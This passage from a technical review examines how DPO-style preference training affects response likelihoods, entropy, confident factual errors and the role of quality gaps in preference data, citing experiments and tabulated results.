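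Their estimates are also inconsistent. They obtained the figures above by training a separate model to represent the preferences. In theory, estimating the entropy from DPO-trained models measures the same thing, but when they did this on Magpie-Pro, they got 236 to 426 nats. Three of the four DPO estimates are below the reference model's 418 nats, including one that they flag as a possible outlier. By their rule, those three runs should have reinforced the policy instead of smoothing it.

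### Likelihood over-optimization

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how the likelihood of chosen responses relates to answer quality. They trained two of Cohere's Command R chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with an anchoring term, and tried six settings of each loss.

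During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. They also had each model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the reward model scores the trained model's answer $r_1$ and the other model's answer $r_2$, the trained model's win probability is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$.

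Win probability did not rise steadily with the likelihood of chosen responses, and the highest likelihood did not give the best answers. A quadratic curve fitted the points better than a straight line, with a typical error about 24% smaller for the 7B model and 26% smaller for the 35B model. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but a reduction of about a quarter suggests that the relationship is curved.

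The widest gap between chosen and rejected responses did not give the best results either. With DPO and IPO, runs with very wide gaps often got worse after about 1,000 steps. Shi and colleagues also mapped win probability against the likelihoods of both responses. The best results tended to lie in the middle of the range, not where the chosen likelihood was highest and the rejected likelihood lowest, as they would if separating the responses were all that mattered.

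Answer length does not seem to explain the pattern. The correlation between the likelihood of chosen responses and the length of the models' answers was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger one, and neither differed significantly from zero.

Most of this evidence is correlational. The points come from runs with different losses, settings and training times, which can affect answers in other ways, and several points come from the same run. The closest thing to a direct test was adding a supervised term on the chosen responses to DPO, at four strengths and three values of $\beta$. The term hardly changed the win probability when it hardly changed the likelihood of chosen responses, and the answers did not always improve when it raised that likelihood.

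Shi and colleagues think a slightly lower likelihood helps because it makes the output more varied. Among models trained with the same loss, those with less likely chosen responses used a wider range of word sequences across their answers. But models with more likely chosen responses did better on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The best likelihood may therefore be higher for recalling facts than for open-ended requests.

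### Warning signs

If a moderate fall is useful and a large one is harmful, developers need to know when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose watching two quantities. The first is the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens. In DPO and IPO runs, this entropy rose early in training and often began to fall around when win probability peaked.

For example, suppose only two tokens are likely, with the chosen response's token at 80% and an alternative at 20%. The entropy is then 0.72 bits. As the chosen token becomes less likely, entropy rises to 1 bit when both tokens have 50%, then falls back to 0.72 bits if the alternative reaches 80%. The chosen token loses probability throughout, so only the fall in entropy shows that the alternative has become the more likely token.

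These curves may reconcile two explanations of displacement that seem to conflict. Won and colleagues say that training flattens the distribution, while Ren and Sutherland describe a squeezing effect that concentrates it on the most likely tokens. Entropy rises and then falls, which would fit flattening early in training and squeezing later.

The second warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy among these tokens kept rising, but probability increasingly moved to tokens outside the top ten. The output became more random, which can make a model mix languages, for example. A developer who watched only the entropy would miss this failure.

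### Later results on likelihood and answer quality

Won and colleagues' experiments support the split between factual questions and open-ended requests. Their DPO variant, DPO-PG, raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers or maintains that of rejected ones. They compared it with DPO at four values of $\beta$, using two datasets, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard and ratings on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

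| Dataset and method | Arena-Hard (%) | WildBench rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, DPO | 18.5 to 23.4 | 1141.7 to 1146.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG | 19.6 | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO | 25.4 to 30.0 | 1136.9 to 1148.7 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO-PG | 24.0 | 1130.1 |

On Arena-Hard, DPO-PG scored lower than all but one of the DPO runs, but it ranked above DPO overall on eight question-answering benchmarks covering factual knowledge, common sense and math. Won and colleagues saw similar trends with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. DPO-PG changes how the whole model trains, so the likelihood of chosen responses may not be the only cause of these differences, but the direction of the results matches what Shi and colleagues found.

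In Meng and colleagues' sweep of SimPO's target margin, the win rate rose and then fell as chosen responses became less likely, which also fits the idea that an intermediate likelihood is best. In Xu and colleagues' label-smoothing runs, by contrast, preference accuracy hardly changed with the margin.

### Confident errors on factual questions

A wide margin could also make a model too sure of wrong answers, a harm that win rates don't measure. *The Alignment Paradox*, from September 2026, tests this with 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects. It counts a wrong answer as a confident error when the typical probability of the answer's tokens is at least 95%. Filtering out uncertain answers would not catch these errors.

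Chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models they were trained from. DPO is one of several causes. In one open series of Llama 3.1 models, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The study tracks a first-token margin, which is the difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens when the model begins its answer, usually to a question that was not in the preference data. The margin in DPO's loss instead compares the log-probabilities of two complete, fixed responses to a training prompt, one chosen and one rejected. If both responses in a pair start with the same word, for instance, DPO can separate them widely without changing the first-token margin on that prompt.

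*The Alignment Paradox* proves that DPO keeps widening the response margin and concludes that the first-token margin must grow too. That conclusion does not follow, because the responses can separate at later tokens. Experiments are needed to determine whether the two margins grow together.

In the main test of whether a less likely chosen response means worse answers, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model for one pass over 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using three values of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses further before the training signal fades.

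| $\beta$ | First-token margin | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.785 | 1,595 | 47.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.902 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.071 | 1,701 | 46.8% |

A difference between logits is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a margin of 3.785 means the top token is about 44 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 4.071 means it is about 59 times as likely. The model made 106 additional confident errors at $\beta = 0.05$ compared with $\beta = 0.20$, about one for every 210 questions.

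Other results in the same study are evidence against a simple link between margins and errors. Before DPO, the model had a first-token margin of 3.609 but made 1,615 confident errors, more than after DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.20. Training on Anthropic HH instead of UltraFeedback gave a smaller first-token margin, 3.665 compared with 3.902, and much smaller margins on the training pairs. Yet it produced 1,718 confident errors, 88 more than UltraFeedback did, which is nearly as large a difference as a fourfold change in $\beta$ made.

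### Capping the margin

The study's remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO, puts a cap on each pair's reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\beta m,\, M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log |V|}\right).$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\gamma$ sets how much uncertainty lowers the cap. Once a pair reaches the cap, its loss is constant, so it stops contributing to the gradient. Unlike IPO, this loss does not reduce a margin that exceeds the cap. The cap applies to the margin between responses, so it can limit the first-token margin only indirectly.

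With $M_0 = 3$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is at a relative margin of 30 nats when the reference model is certain of its first token. If the entropy is 0.9 nats, about the starting model's average on the factual questions, the cap is at 25 nats. Adjusting the cap for entropy made little difference. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 153 confident errors after plain DPO, 142 with a fixed cap and 138 with the adjusted cap.

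Across the sweep of $\beta$, the capped models made between 1,591 and 1,599 confident errors. The capped model made practically as many as plain DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.20, but 102 fewer at 0.05. The cap therefore helped mainly where plain DPO had widened the first-token margin most.

The effect was much larger when the researchers trained on the 3,000 pairs for ten passes. DPO's confident errors rose to 2,409 after eight passes, and the capped model made 35% fewer. DPO's count then fell to 2,137 by the tenth pass, even though its first-token margin kept growing. By then, DPO's share of correct answers had fallen from 47.6% after one pass to 42.9%, while the capped model's was still 47.6%.

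Stopping DPO after its first pass would have achieved about three quarters of the cap's reduction in confident errors. Plain DPO made 1,630 of these errors after one pass, and the capped model made 1,480 after ten. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid training repeatedly on the same few pairs, but much weaker evidence against the margins that DPO reaches in a single pass.

### The quality gap in the data

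A learned margin measures how far training has separated two responses in the policy's probabilities. The quality gap exists before training and measures how much better raters think one response is. DPO's loss uses only the label saying which response is preferred, not the size of the quality gap. Evidence that large quality gaps make good or bad training data is therefore not direct evidence about large learned margins.

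He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested how the quality gap affects DPO. They collected responses from 17 models and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score each from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three equally large sets of pairs, with gaps of 1 point, 2 to 3 points, or at least 4 points. Averaged over the benchmarks, training on the moderate gaps beat training on small gaps by 1.3 points and on large gaps by 5.4. On Arena-Hard, it beat small gaps by only 0.2 points but large gaps by 11.8.

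He and colleagues explain that small gaps contain too much rating noise and that large gaps lead to over-fitting. But the groups also differ in quality. With a maximum score of 9, a gap of at least 4 means that the rejected response scored 5 or less. In a separate comparison with similar gaps, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.4 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Poor responses may therefore explain part of the weak result for large gaps. If those responses are also unlikely under the policy, the squeezing effect could add to the harm, though the experiment did not measure this.

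When He and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, switching to moderate gaps raised the average score by only 0.45 points. Requiring higher-scoring responses then added 1.36 points, and choosing prompts on which different models received similar scores added another 1.07. The size of the gap seems to matter less than the quality of the responses, at least once the data are reasonably clean.

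The source of the responses mattered even more, which is relevant to the KL argument. The table shows the average score on three benchmarks when the model being trained wrote half the responses.

| Responses written by the model being trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Some chosen and some rejected | 29.4 |
| All chosen | 23.4 |
| All rejected | 15.9 |
| No preference training | 16.9 |

When the model wrote all the rejected responses and other models wrote the chosen ones, the rejected responses most resembled the reference model's samples. By the KL argument, almost any change to the policy should lower their average log-probability, while the chosen responses could become more or less likely. He et al. attribute the poor result to DPO suppressing the model's own output. They suspect that in both one-sided setups the model learned to recognize who wrote a response rather than which response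 was better. If so, DPO could widen the margin on every training pair without teaching the model anything about quality.
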